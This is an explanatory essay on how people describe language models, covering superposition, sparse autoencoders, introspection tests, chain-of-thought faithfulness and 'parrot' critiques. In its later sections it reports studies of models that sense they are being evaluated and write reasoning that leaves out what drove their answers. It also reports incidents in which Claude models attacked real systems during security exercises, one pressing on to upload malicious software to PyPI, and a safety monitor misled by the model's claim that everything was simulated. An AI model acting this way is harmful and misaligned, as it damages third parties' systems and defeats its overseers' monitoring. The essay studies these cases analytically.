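Three features can share two dimensions if their directions point 120 degrees apart, like the blades of a wind turbine. Let A be (1, 0), B be (−0.5, 0.87) and C be (−0.5, −0.87). The network adds up the directions of whichever features are present. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the total with that feature's direction and replaces negative results with zero:

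| Features present | Total | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that occurs alone comes through perfectly, two that occur together each come through at half strength, and all three together cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well for features that rarely occur together, which is true of most subjects that a text might mention. It also makes the individual numbers polysemantic, because all three features change the first number.

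Higher-dimensional spaces have room for many more features. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.1 in size, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Thousands of features could share a 100-dimensional space with modest interference if only a few were present at a time.

Superposition explains polysemantic units well, but it remains a hypothesis about large models. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) cites research suggesting that some features don't correspond to single directions.

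### Features and circuits are metaphors too

Many researchers have responded by studying features instead of neurons and tracing how features and heads combine into "circuits", including in Claude. The GPT-2 heads that together produce "Mary" in the sentence about the shop are one such circuit. The term "circuit" fits insofar as the parts depend on one another and removing one changes the result.

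The circuit metaphor fits less well in that the wires in an electrical circuit are separate, whereas all the parts of a transformer add to the same stream, so a researcher has to choose which small contributions to leave out of the diagram. "Circuit" also suggests that an engineer designed the model and knows what each part is for. This reduces any impression of agency, but it could lead people to overestimate how well anyone understands the model.

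Elhage and colleagues compare their work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. A person usually wrote the program's original source code, and a good reconstruction should resemble it, but a trained network never had source code. The comparison therefore assumes that there is one correct reconstruction to find, and recent experiments have called that assumption into question.

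The word "feature" can mean either a direction inside the network or the property of the text that the direction represents. For example, "we found the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge" could mean that the model represents the bridge somehow, or that one particular direction represents it, and these claims need different evidence. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the philosophical terms "vehicle" for the internal part and "content" for what it represents.

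### Testing sparse autoencoders

The most popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network meant to undo superposition. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction and adds the results to rebuild the original vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few non-zero numbers. Researchers treat each direction as a feature and usually ask a language model to describe the texts that activate it.

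If these features were the network's own parts, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs that differed only in their random starting values. For a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30% of one autoencoder's features had a close match in the other. With nine smaller autoencoders for another model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched features had convincing descriptions, so a feature can be easy to describe and still not appear in another autoencoder.

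In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results from 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The average is probably higher than in Paulo and Belrose's work because the definition of a match was looser and the autoencoders were smaller. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with smaller autoencoders.

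Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were more often about spelling and punctuation. Those from different runs still covered much the same region of the activation space, so they weren't just noise. Each run seems to have divided that region differently, as two people might choose different pairs of axes for the same plane.

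Completeness is harder to test, because nobody has a list of a real model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used data made from 3,200 invented features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, each of the four types of autoencoder tested accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. They found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. When every feature was equally common, the best type recovered 99.9%, so the task is possible in principle.

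Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real models while fixing some of their parts at random values, or keeping them close to those values. These handicapped versions scored almost as well as normal ones:

| Test | Handicapped | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

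This is strong evidence that the standard tests can't show whether a model itself uses a set of features, but weaker evidence that autoencoders learn nothing. One of the handicapped versions could turn each random direction by up to 37 degrees. In one of the models studied, which has 2,304 dimensions, that is enough to raise a random direction's cosine similarity to almost any chosen direction from about 0 to 0.6. Random directions also wouldn't reappear across runs the way most of Gerasimov's did.

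In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used autoencoder features to detect properties of text, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They tested on 113 datasets whether adding autoencoders would help a researcher who already had simpler methods. In ordinary conditions, the procedure for selecting a method for each dataset chose the autoencoder for 14 of them, and average performance fell slightly. They found no consistent gain with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data either.

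Features have done better at changing what models write. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, simple methods beat autoencoders at steering a model towards a topic. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that poor labels were partly to blame. They matched features with the tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and adjusted the strength of each feature separately. Steering then worked almost as well as LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of extra parameters, but worse than asking the model to mention the topic. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best pairs of feature and label, so their result shows only that some features have the effects their labels describe.

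### Is there one right way to take a network apart?

Some researchers hoped that a complete list of features would let them verify, for example, that a model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose conclude that it is better to see the features as one useful way of dividing up the activations.

Williams and colleagues think researchers should have expected this all along. In the philosophy of science, a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organized so that they produce a phenomenon, and one system can contain mechanisms at several levels. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a single step or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both descriptions are valid, and the choice depends on what the biologist wants to explain. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does.

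This answers the complaint that different runs produce different features, but it doesn't address the other results against autoencoders. If simpler methods detect concepts just as well, the features have not yet met Williams and colleagues' own standard, at least for that task. It also doesn't make it possible to rule out lies, because an inspector with an incomplete list of features can't tell whether the missing ones matter.

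Williams and colleagues also ask what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another, such as cats rather than cat-shaped objects. A correlation in one dataset isn't enough, as the BERT example showed. On the account they favour, a representation must carry information about something and help produce behaviour appropriate to that thing. The sentiment unit has a fairly good claim to meet both conditions, unlike a unit that merely activates on reviews.

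### What the brain comparison contributes and suggests

Neuroscience has given AI researchers useful experiments. A neuroscientist can plot a cell's tuning curve by showing an animal lines at many angles and recording how strongly the cell responds to each. An AI researcher can likewise record how strongly a unit responds to each sentence in a set. Ablation, which usually means setting a part's output to zero, resembles the study of patients or animals with brain lesions. Such studies are much easier in a network, where researchers can record every activation exactly, repeat an input as often as they like and undo the damage.

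The methods also share a weakness. Removing a fuse silences a radio, but the fuse doesn't receive broadcasts. Likewise, a model that fails a task when a unit is removed may need that unit for a reason unrelated to the task.

Superposition makes damage even harder to interpret. In the example with three features, deleting the second number leaves A intact but turns both B and C into (−0.5, 0), so they can no longer be told apart. A reader who imagines a small stroke wiping out one word or one face would wrongly expect a single feature to disappear.

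The comparison also misleads people about learning. In a brain, connections grow and disappear throughout life, and Hu and colleagues describe how this may protect old memories while new ones form. A transformer's parameters stay the same while people use it, so talking to a chatbot doesn't train its units as practice trains a brain. Training a network on a new task can overwrite what it learned before. Still, a learning method can work well without being biologically realistic, and Hu and colleagues describe the standard one as highly effective on conventional computers.

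The name "neuron" has the most influence on beliefs about sentience, where the comparison has the least support. McCulloch and Pitts proposed a smallest unit of mental activity, the "psychon", and identified it with the activity of a single neuron. Anyone who took that literally might see a mental event in every positive activation. But the formula for a unit also describes many calculations that nobody thinks are sentient, such as a shop discount that starts above a certain total.

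The opposite argument, that a model can't feel because it is only multiplication and addition, is no better. One can also describe one ion channel without mentioning feelings, yet people have them. Some philosophers think sentience depends on the biology of living cells, in which case the differences between units and neurons may be decisive. Others think it depends on how a system is organized, whatever its material. If so, the organization of the whole network is important, and whether its units resemble neurons matters very little.

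## Are activations and written reasoning steps thoughts?

People who describe a model as thinking use the word "thoughts" for two things. One is activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. In the announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic wrote that these numbers "encode Claude's thoughts". The other is the chain of thought, the text that many models write before their final answer. Chatbots often show this text under a label such as "thinking". *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) objects to interfaces whose blinking dots and spinners "frame computation as reflection".

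A chain of thought consists of ordinary tokens, which the model uses as input when generating later tokens. Activations are internal to the network, and they can produce the answer in a quite different way from the one the text describes.

When a person thinks it's about to rain, the thought tends to affect what they do next. They can usually report the thought, and having it may feel like something. Someone who hears that a model has thoughts may expect the same of the model. Researchers can test whether an internal state affects what a model does and whether the model can report it, but they have no accepted test for whether having the state feels like anything.

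### A rhyme chosen in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, even though it produces one token at a time and didn't need a rhyme until the end of that line.

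If these features act as a plan, changing them should change both the last word and the words that lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues found both effects. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model built its line towards "habit" instead. When they added features for "green" to a poem about rain, it wrote "And all the world is wet and green". When they inserted a planned word into each of 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time.

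This is strong evidence that the model sometimes selects a word early and writes towards it. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Lindsey and colleagues found planning features in only about half the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They find features by studying a substitute network that copies the original imperfectly. The interventions therefore matter because they change the original model's activations and measure its output. "Plan" is a fair word for what they found, as long as readers don't also picture a poet weighing up the two rhymes and preferring one.

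### An answer and a wrong account of it

The same model correctly added 36 and 59 using two routes in parallel. One estimated a total near 92. The other calculated the total's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the computation for this longer prompt and found the same two routes, not the method the model had described. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating human explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process.

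This means that asking a model how it solved a problem is a poor way to find out. It doesn't rule out calling the calculation a thought, because people are also often wrong about how they reached an answer.

### Can a model report what researchers insert?

To check a model's reports about itself, researchers need to know what is in its activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey therefore added known concepts to the activations. For example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a text in capital letters and subtracted those for a control text, which gave a vector that roughly represents "all caps". Lindsey then added this vector to the residual stream, told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts", and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did and connected the thought with loudness or shouting.

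Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the inserted concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. The commercial Claude models gave no false positives in 100 trials with nothing inserted.

If researchers insert "love" into a model's activations and ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love" only because the insertion has made the word "love" more likely. Asking whether it notices anything unusual is a better test, because inserting "love" doesn't directly make "yes" more likely. Lindsey acknowledges that a correct "yes" is only indirect evidence that the model represents something about its own state.

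Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected an insertion in up to 53.9% of coherent trials and correctly named the concept in up to 13.9%. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model claimed to detect anything in control trials.

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses about the inserted concept, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the concept, we'd expect near misses, such as "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something odd has happened but can't identify it. On this view, the models name the right concept only when the insertion has pushed their text towards it. In a further experiment that supports this view, Lederman and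 Mahowald made the model's earlier reply contain the concept's name. Correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8% in one of Qwen's layers, while detection rose by at most 11.4 percentage points in any layer.

Even the evidence for detection is weaker than the clean control trials suggest. With one setting that worked well, insertions also led Qwen to claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the real question more often than to these, but with insertions at many other layers, it was just as likely to report an insertion in a different model as in itself.

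Training can greatly improve this ability. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Rivera (2025) raised a small model's accuracy from 0.4% to 85% by training it on the task. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that detection depends largely on the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A low score may therefore mean only that nobody has trained the model to report its states.

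A high score wouldn't show that the model has experiences, either. A car's temperature gauge is accurate and depends on the engine in the right way, but nobody infers that the car feels hot. In some of Lindsey's trials, Opus 4.1 claimed to have an emotional reaction to the inserted concept. The experiment can confirm that the model detected and named the concept, but it can't test whether the model felt the emotion. The rhyming experiment has the same limit, because an intervention can show that a state has certain effects but can't show whether having those effects is enough for experience.

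### Translating activations into English

The newest method produces descriptions that look much more like thoughts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation vector into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards both for making the rebuilt vector close to the original, and the trained systems recover 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

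This goal doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept them readable by first training the system on summaries of ordinary text and then penalizing it for moving too far from that style.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6, and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as they intended. The descriptions therefore contain information that matters to what the model writes. But they also contain inventions, such as a quotation about wearing a white jacket when the prompt had no such quotation. The researchers recommend looking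 for recurring themes rather than relying on single claims.

The most important use so far is to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found such signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never wrote that it was suspicious. It also found them on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that in such cases Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated. They also write that "the model's true belief is unobservable", but support their interpretation by showing that the signs become rarer when they make the tests more realistic.

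Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that something other than a belief could behave this way. A state that merely registered artificial-looking prompts would also be more common in tests and fade as the tests became more realistic. They object more generally that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book but reveals little about its plot.

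Some evidence supports this objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Chalnev's study of a similar system. The system's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers were better at extracting properties from the same activations. The paper also cites Anurin's finding that the autoencoders released for open models mostly summarize the input. A system trained to rebuild one model's activations could also use another model's descriptions, though it worked less well with them. A description that transfers between models is probably more about the text both models received than about anything specific to one of them.

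More training doesn't necessarily make the descriptions more truthful. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that, as training continued in open models, the descriptions predicted behaviour better but included more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their Claude systems was substantial but stayed roughly constant during training.

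The method's descriptions are unreliable but still useful as leads, provided that somebody checks them. In one exercise, automated investigators had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. They succeeded 12–15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% without them. However, the subtitle of Anthropic's announcement, "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", implies that the method produces a transcript.

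### Does the written reasoning show what produced the answer?

A chain of thought is easier to read than activations, but it may leave out what determined the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues steered models towards wrong answers, for instance by making option A the right answer in every worked example in the prompt. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

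In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models trained to reason at length. They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note claiming that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

*What's the plan?* (2026) points out that a model that writes a justification for a suggested answer must already represent that answer in some way. The chain of thought then resembles the second line of the couplet, which the model wrote to reach a word it had already chosen.

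These studies show that written reasoning is often incomplete, but the hints gave the answer away, so the models could use them without writing anything. The results are therefore a poor guide to how models solve problems when they aren't given the answer.

Kambhampati and colleagues object more broadly in a 2025 paper that urges researchers to stop treating intermediate tokens as thinking. They argue that the text looks like human reasoning because models learn from text in which people reason. Training often rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't directly encourage valid steps. Users who read the steps as reasons may then trust a wrong answer because the steps look careful.

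Their strongest evidence comes from experiments in which Stechly, Kambhampati and others trained small transformers to solve mazes. The models learned to write out a search through the maze, followed by a path to the exit. For some models, the researchers replaced the searches in the training data with searches from unrelated mazes. These models solved about as many mazes as those trained on correct searches, and sometimes more when the mazes were of an unfamiliar kind. The written searches evidently helped even though they were not valid searches of the maze being solved.

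This refutes the idea that intermediate text can help only if it is sound reasoning. But it doesn't show that the text's meaning is irrelevant in large language models, which learn from far more varied material and often have to use a particular intermediate result.

We can also expect written steps to matter on hard problems, because a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many operations it can do one after another before it produces a token. Haiku could add 36 and 59 within that limit. For a calculation with hundreds of dependent steps, a model can get further by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by making the hints more complicated, so that a model had to work something out to use them. The models then generally did the working in their chains of thought, where a monitor could see it.

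Anthropic provides evidence of both kinds in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. One was an internal research model that eventually recognized a real company and stopped attacking it. Anthropic replayed the model's run from that point many times and sometimes inserted a statement at the start of its reasoning:

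| Inserted statement | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Neutral | 14% |
| The environment is simulated | 0% |
| The environment is real | 100% |

A sentence in the chain of thought can completely change what a model does, but in another of the incidents, what the model wrote made little difference. Claude Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code. Anthropic replayed this moment with added evidence that the internet was real. This increased the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of replays both with and without the added evidence.

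The two cases involved different models and different kinds of statements. Anthropic inserted a flat assertion in one, and Mythos 5 mostly wrote hedged doubts in the other. But the contrast shows why "thinking" and "mere tokens" are both poor general labels. People who hear "thinking" may assume that a written doubt will restrain the model, while those who hear "mere tokens" may wrongly assume that editing the text would change nothing.

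Software can also take a chain of thought at face value. When Anthropic tested one of its automatic monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the chain of thought's claim that everything was simulated. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50%.

### One sentence, three readings

Anthropic summarized part of the problem by writing that Claude "tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence" of being connected to the real internet. Most readers will understand this immediately, but it can mean at least three things:

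| Reading | What the sentence claims |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | During the incidents, Claude's text and actions fitted the evidence less well than its answers did when it saw the same evidence alone. |
| Computational | Something else in the context reduced or changed the effect of the evidence on the network's output. |
| Mental | Claude had a belief or a wish that kept it from accepting what the evidence showed. |

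The behavioural reading has the best support. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident in isolation, and the copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognized signs of the real internet in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because only the copies had to answer a direct question. The comparison for the internal research model is fairer, because its figures come from a period when it was trying to work out whether the systems were real. It classified 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% for a separate copy.

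On the computational reading, the earlier text must have affected how the network processed new evidence. Experiments support this too. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic added a reminder of the exercise's limits just before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier, so a few turns of the model's own activity weakened the reminder's effect. Lindsey and colleagues did this kind of tracing for the rhyme, but nobody has yet traced the features or attention heads responsible here, so the computational account is still only an outline.

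The mental reading is the hardest to support, and the two verbs in Anthropic's sentence suggest versions of it that we would judge very differently in a person. "Disregard" implies that Claude noticed the evidence and set it aside, while "misinterpret" implies only that Claude made a mistake.

Anthropic looked in the activations for signs that Mythos 5 had noticed its environment was real. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them the English descriptions of its activations indicated that the environment was real. Elsewhere, the descriptions included phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic calls this evidence weak and points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the description may only have summarized the text. Anurin's results would also lead us to expect such a summary.

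In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, it wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on Claude's own statements. It also acknowledged that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

### Dennett's stance and Shanahan's caution

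The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered one answer with his "intentional stance", which Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe as a strategy of treating a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals in order to predict and explain what it does. So and colleagues give the example of predicting that a bird will fly away because it knows a cat is coming and is afraid of being eaten, which we can do without knowing anything about the bird's brain. Dennett went further and argued that if such predictions work reliably for a wide range of behaviour, there is no additional fact about whether the system really has beliefs.

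Some mental descriptions fail this test. One is the claim that Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation and would otherwise have held back. This claim predicts that evidence of a real internet should make the model more cautious, but in Anthropic's replays such evidence made no clear difference. Only an unambiguous line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of replays. The description "it was set on finishing the task and would stop only if told outright" predicts these results better.

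In another of the incidents, attributing a belief to the model predicts its behaviour well. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. If the model believed it had permission, evidence that the company was real shouldn't stop it, but evidence that it lacked permission should. Anthropic tested both kinds of evidence. The model acted against the target in about 69% of unmodified replays and about 67% when a record showed that the business was years old. A banner prohibiting access reduced the rate to about 23%, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. For Dennett, results like these justify saying that the model believed it had permission.

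A weakness of this approach is that anyone can explain almost any behaviour afterwards by choosing suitable beliefs and desires. The description of Mythos 5 as set on finishing its task has this problem, because it was fitted to results already known. It would be better supported if it correctly predicted the outcome of a new experiment.

Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London who also works at Google DeepMind, is more wary of such words. In comments reported by VentureBeat on the paper *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan accepts that it is harmless to say a watch "doesn't realize" the clocks have changed, because nobody is misled. But language models are so capable that people can easily forget the words are shorthand. When a model completes "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi", Shanahan argues that knowing this word is likely to come next isn't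 the same as knowing where Burundi is. People learn what words mean in a world they share with others, whereas a model learns from text alone.

Tracing experiments are evidence against part of this argument. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that features for Texas were active as it produced the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model did more than associate "Dallas" with "Austin", although it apparently used that direct shortcut too. But Shanahan could reply that relating representations of Texas and Austin still doesn't put the model in contact with either place.

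That reply is weaker for models that act. The internal research model sent requests to outside systems, examined their security certificates and timed their responses to find out whether the systems were real. It drew the wrong conclusion, but its words had some connection to things outside the text. Shanahan allows for this kind of change and thinks people may need long experience with these systems to learn how best to talk about them.

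Dennett would accept the statement "Opus 4.7 believed it had permission" if predictions based on it kept working, while Shanahan would treat it as shorthand that needs a warning. But both approaches count against Anthropic's July claim about what Claude believed. That claim rested mainly on what the models had written about themselves, and when Anthropic later tested it on Mythos 5, the predictions mostly failed.

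## Do "autocomplete" and "parrot" underrate language models?

Shanahan warns that people may take words like "knows" and "believes" too literally when they apply them to a language model. Other critics avoid such words and call the model autocomplete, a stochastic parrot or a blurry JPEG of the web. These names make the model sound simple, and many people conclude from them that it can't do much.

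### What the metaphors were for

Autocomplete is the phone feature that suggests the next word, and no single person seems to have been the first to compare language models to it. The comparison accurately describes how a model writes, one token at a time, from probabilities. It also helps explain why models invent facts, since nothing in that process checks whether a sentence is true. In the American case Mata v. Avianca, which Lin mentions, lawyers cited court decisions that a chatbot had made up.

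*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) introduced the parrot as a metaphor for a model that joins up pieces of language according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means involving chance. The metaphor was one part of a critique of the race to build larger models. The paper recommended that developers first consider environmental impact and financial cost, document their training data carefully, and look for research directions other than size. In a University of Washington article, Bender said that a model's text seems coherent and readers may believe that a person is addressing them, but the model "has no communicative intent".

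The metaphor in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) already allowed for errors that look precise. The article begins with a German construction company that photocopied a floor plan in 2013. The plan's three rooms had areas of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three 14.13. The copier's compression had treated the three labels as the same and stored only one, yet the wrong numbers looked perfectly sharp. NextDraft's *Blurred Speech* quotes Chiang applying the same idea to a chatbot's "hallucinations".

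Lin argues that such phrases become "folk theories" when people detach them from the original argument and treat them as complete accounts of what a model is. In April 2026, the author policies of the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science made a similar claim, stating that language models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking".

### From "predicts the next token" to "can't do it"

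The reasoning behind such claims usually has three steps:

1. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token.
2. Therefore, the model only matches surface patterns in text.
3. Therefore, it can't do a task that requires more than that, such as solving a new problem in physics.

A training objective scores a network's output and leaves open how the network computes it, so the second step doesn't follow from the first. Suppose the training text contains many correct sums of two ten-digit numbers. There are about 10²⁰ possible pairs, so almost every sum is new to the model. If the model treated all digits as equally likely, it would give each correct digit a probability of one in ten, and an ideal code based on its predictions would need about 33 bits to record ten digits. If the model could add, the code would need almost none. Next-token prediction therefore rewards the ability to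 add, as long as the network can represent the calculation and training finds it.

The objective doesn't guarantee this result. There are only 10,000 pairs of whole numbers below 100, and a model could predict their sums just as well by memorizing them. The objective also doesn't determine the method, as Claude 3.5 Haiku shows when it adds by two routes and plans its rhymes. To find out what a model has learned, researchers have to test it on new cases or trace its computation.

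The first step is also incomplete, because companies usually continue training the model on examples of good responses, and then reward whole responses that people prefer or that contain the right answer. Lin stresses that this later training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it isn't a filter on top of an unchanged autocomplete.

Products can also extend a language model's abilities by connecting it to outside tools. GeneGPT, which connects a model to genetic databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. The network in GeneGPT still predicts one token at a time, but some of those tokens form database requests.

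People also call models "the average of the internet", which confuses everything a model might write with its most typical output. If a model has a 1% chance of writing a correct solution, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one. A reliable checker can then pick it out. The phrase is more accurate when there is no such checker. Lin cites research in which stories written with a model's help seemed more creative individually but resembled one another more.

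### "Just a Markov model"

Shalizi points out that a transformer is a Markov model: it predicts the next token from only a limited number of previous ones. As with kernel smoothing, Shalizi contrasts dismissing the model as "Just a Markov Model" with being astonished that anyone can do so much with one. Students can build Markov models of language in a first programming course, and researchers have tried many refinements, but Shalizi knows of no earlier one that came close to today's language models. The label applies to both a homework exercise and Claude, so we can infer very little about a model's ability from it.

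The label does imply one limit. In Shalizi's example, a fair coin repeatedly decides whether to add a single 0 or a pair of 1s to a sequence, so unbroken runs of 1s always have an even length. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, a program only has to track whether the length of the current run is odd or even. A Markov model can't determine this if its whole context consists of 1s, but with a context of 100 symbols, that would happen only about once in 10¹⁵ predictions. A language model that writes notes before answering could also record "odd" or "even" and copy the note forward, though we can't tell from the label whether a given model would learn to do so.

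### Fifty problems in physics

If models could only match surface patterns, they should fail at research problems whose answers nobody has published. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 such problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to gravity. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. They turned the answers into numbers that nobody could easily guess, then tested five AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as software for running programs:

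| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

One problem requires adapting a published calculation from a five-dimensional spacetime to a four-dimensional one, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day. With web search, Gemini and GLM found the paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Someone who thinks of language models as parrots would expect this kind of mistake, but GPT-6 Astra solved the problem correctly.

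Many of the problems depend on formulas from earlier papers, yet the models scored about the same without web search. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized much of the literature. But the formulas alone don't give the answers, so the models still have to solve the problems.

Some of the specialists had used AI tools while working on their problems, so a few answers could have leaked into training data. But leaks can't easily explain the most striking results, several cases in which Astra's answer didn't match the specialist's and the specialist then found an error in their own solution. A model repeating leaked solutions would have repeated the errors too.

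Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because solving them means applying known techniques to new cases. Other tests give more mixed results. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could work out what happens when the conditions of a theory change. Without tools, the models solved between 19% and 74% of the 43 problems, and even with tools they made conceptual errors.

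In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), the best models scored above 95% on 75 problems in quantum field theory, but models sometimes reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't support them. Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, so their test would not have caught this.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A formal proof is a stricter test, because software checks every step. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how closely the number of primes below any given size follows a simple formula. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof developed with Claude, written in 17 million lines of the proof language Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent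 programs had accepted the proof.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and found where to apply them. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude supplied some of the surprising steps, including the length of a chain of constructions at the centre of the argument. The proof is therefore evidence about a model working with an expert, and doesn't show what Claude would have done alone.

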